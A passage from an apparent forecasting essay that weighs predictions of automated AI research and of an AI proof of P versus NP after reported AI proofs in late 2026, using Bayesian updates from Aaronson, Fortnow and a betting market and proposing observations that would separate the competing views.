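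Lifland and colleagues support their dates with several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates in the second half of 2027, with the latest in mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the scenarios that match METR's estimate. But several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so here too the agreeing estimates aren't independent. Lifland and colleagues' earlier forecasts also gave less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November, and they haven't worked out why their model was wrong.

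All these forecasts predate the proofs. In the twelve days after 23 November, hardly any forecaster seems to have published a revised date for automated research. Some commentators gave verdicts without dates. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), for instance, said that AI had crossed a threshold, but noted that people still set the agenda. Forecasts of what AI will prove next have shifted most clearly.

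### P versus NP

P versus NP is now the most watched remaining problem. Aaronson has changed his confidence that P ≠ NP twice this autumn, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out from these changes how strong he must have thought the evidence was. The table compares his changes with those in a betting market.

| Question | Before | After | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is P ≠ NP true? (Aaronson, after the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell) | 97% | 95% | 0.59 |
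| Is P ≠ NP true? (Aaronson, after VP ≠ VNP) | 95% | 96% | 1.26 |
| Will someone settle P versus NP before 2028? (betting market, late November) | 5% | Over 50% | Over 19 |

Aaronson's figures concern whether the statement is true. He won't guess when a proof will come, and a recent experience explains why. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recalls a dinner where someone asked whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis. He advised against being sure of such things, and woke up the next morning to news of the proof.

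The market's rise is much harder to justify. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie's observation that the price went from 5% to over 50% in about a week, and calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. If the right starting price was 20%, a likelihood ratio of 4 is enough to reach 50%. Mowshowitz also thought 16% was too high for a verified answer by the end of 2026, which was 37 days away.

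Lance Fortnow hasn't changed his forecast since June. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), he repeated that he expects no proof in his lifetime, though he would be happy to be wrong.

His main argument is that a proof has to rule out every efficient algorithm. His example is the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. An algorithm for this could be a neural network instead of a search through groups of friends, so a proof would have to show that every possible setting of the network's weights fails. In his June post on Computational Complexity, he gave a stranger example from Bill Gasarch, a made-up method that computes certain numbers from the whole friendship network and bases its answer on the gap between two of them. The method doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude it and infinitely many others.

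A commenter on the June post objected that Alan Turing had also ruled out infinitely many algorithms when he proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Another replied that Turing's result is easier because it sets no time limit. VP ≠ VNP is a better counterexample because it rules out infinitely many circuits and also limits their size. So the number of algorithms can't be the whole obstacle. The greater difficulty is that ordinary programs can do far more than add and multiply.

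Fortnow's argument about methods is stronger. Researchers know almost no way to reason about arbitrary programs except to simulate them, and because of the relativization barrier, simulation isn't enough. He compares using language models to attack P versus NP to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon, because too many steps have to come first. But specialists had long considered proving VP ≠ VNP one of those steps, and AI has now proved it. Unless Fortnow thinks AI was equally likely to do so whether or not a proof of P ≠ NP is within reach, his estimate should have moved at least slightly.

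A commenter named Patrick replied to the December post that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months or days, so being sure that AI will fail would be like being sure that people would fail for centuries. His example was the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Proving it also requires ruling out infinitely many arrangements, and it was eventually proved with techniques that nobody had when Kepler posed it.

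This reply looks strong given Fortnow's own rule of thumb that a solution is always about 50 years away. At that rate, 200 years of research would have a 98% chance of success. If AI can compress that much research into Fortnow's lifetime, he should expect a proof.

But the premise is doubtful. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture in 1998, nearly four centuries after Kepler stated it, using two tools from outside geometry: computers and linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under many constraints. Ten thousand agents that think about one problem for a month don't get such ideas from other fields unless they invent them, and copies of one model may all miss the same idea. Patrick himself is less confident about existing AI.

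Neither side has shown that its timescale is right. AI went from settling its first well-known conjecture to proving VP ≠ VNP in six months, and a lifetime is long by comparison. Fortnow's certainty that no proof will come in his lifetime therefore seems harder to defend than the view that none will come next year.

P versus NP is also a lopsided test of automated research. A proof by AI would be strong evidence of mathematical ability, but continued failure would be only weak evidence that AI can't do research, because human researchers haven't solved the problem either.

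### Observations that would separate the views

An observation is useful if it is much more likely when early automation is coming than when it isn't. The table compares four things that might happen by the end of 2027, using invented probabilities and the earlier example of the forecaster at 30%.

| Observation | Chance with early automation | Chance without | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
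|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves another famous theorem | 98% | 95% | 31% | 15% |
| AI settles P versus NP | 30% | 15% | 46% | 26% |
| A model working alone matches a recent human training method it has never seen | 70% | 30% | 50% | 16% |
| A leading laboratory adopts a training method that AI conceived and tested | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |

Another theorem would hardly move the forecast, although a sudden lack of new theorems would lower it. In his June post, Fortnow suggests easier targets that would at least help settle his disagreement with Patrick. One is to prove that the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any input makes a logical formula true, has no quadratic-time algorithm. He considers this vastly easier than P versus NP but still expected everyone to fail. If AI proved it, his claim that no viable approach exists would be much weaker.

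Success on tasks without a formal check would be stronger evidence about research in general. Epoch AI could repeat its test with the November models and a training method too new to be in their training data. METR could ask again for new tests of AI and see whether its staff would use any of them. Forecasters could also track the gap that Redwood Research describes, AI's 20-fold advantage on easily verified tasks. If it shrinks towards 4-fold because AI has improved at everything else, the ability is spreading. If it grows to 100-fold, AI is mostly improving at what laboratories can check.

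Failure rates would make these results easier to interpret, especially if a company published its list of problems in advance and split it evenly between theorems and research questions with no formal check. A success rate of 40% on the theorems and 2% on the research questions would support the sceptical reading, even if the company announced only its successes.

The most direct evidence would be a laboratory training its main model with a new method devised by an AI, because the laboratory would be risking a great deal of computing power on it. Both the idea and the decision to test it would have to come from the AI, not just the code. Laboratories rarely describe their best methods in public, so outsiders would probably need an evaluator with access like METR's to read the records and find out who first proposed the idea and how many other ideas failed.
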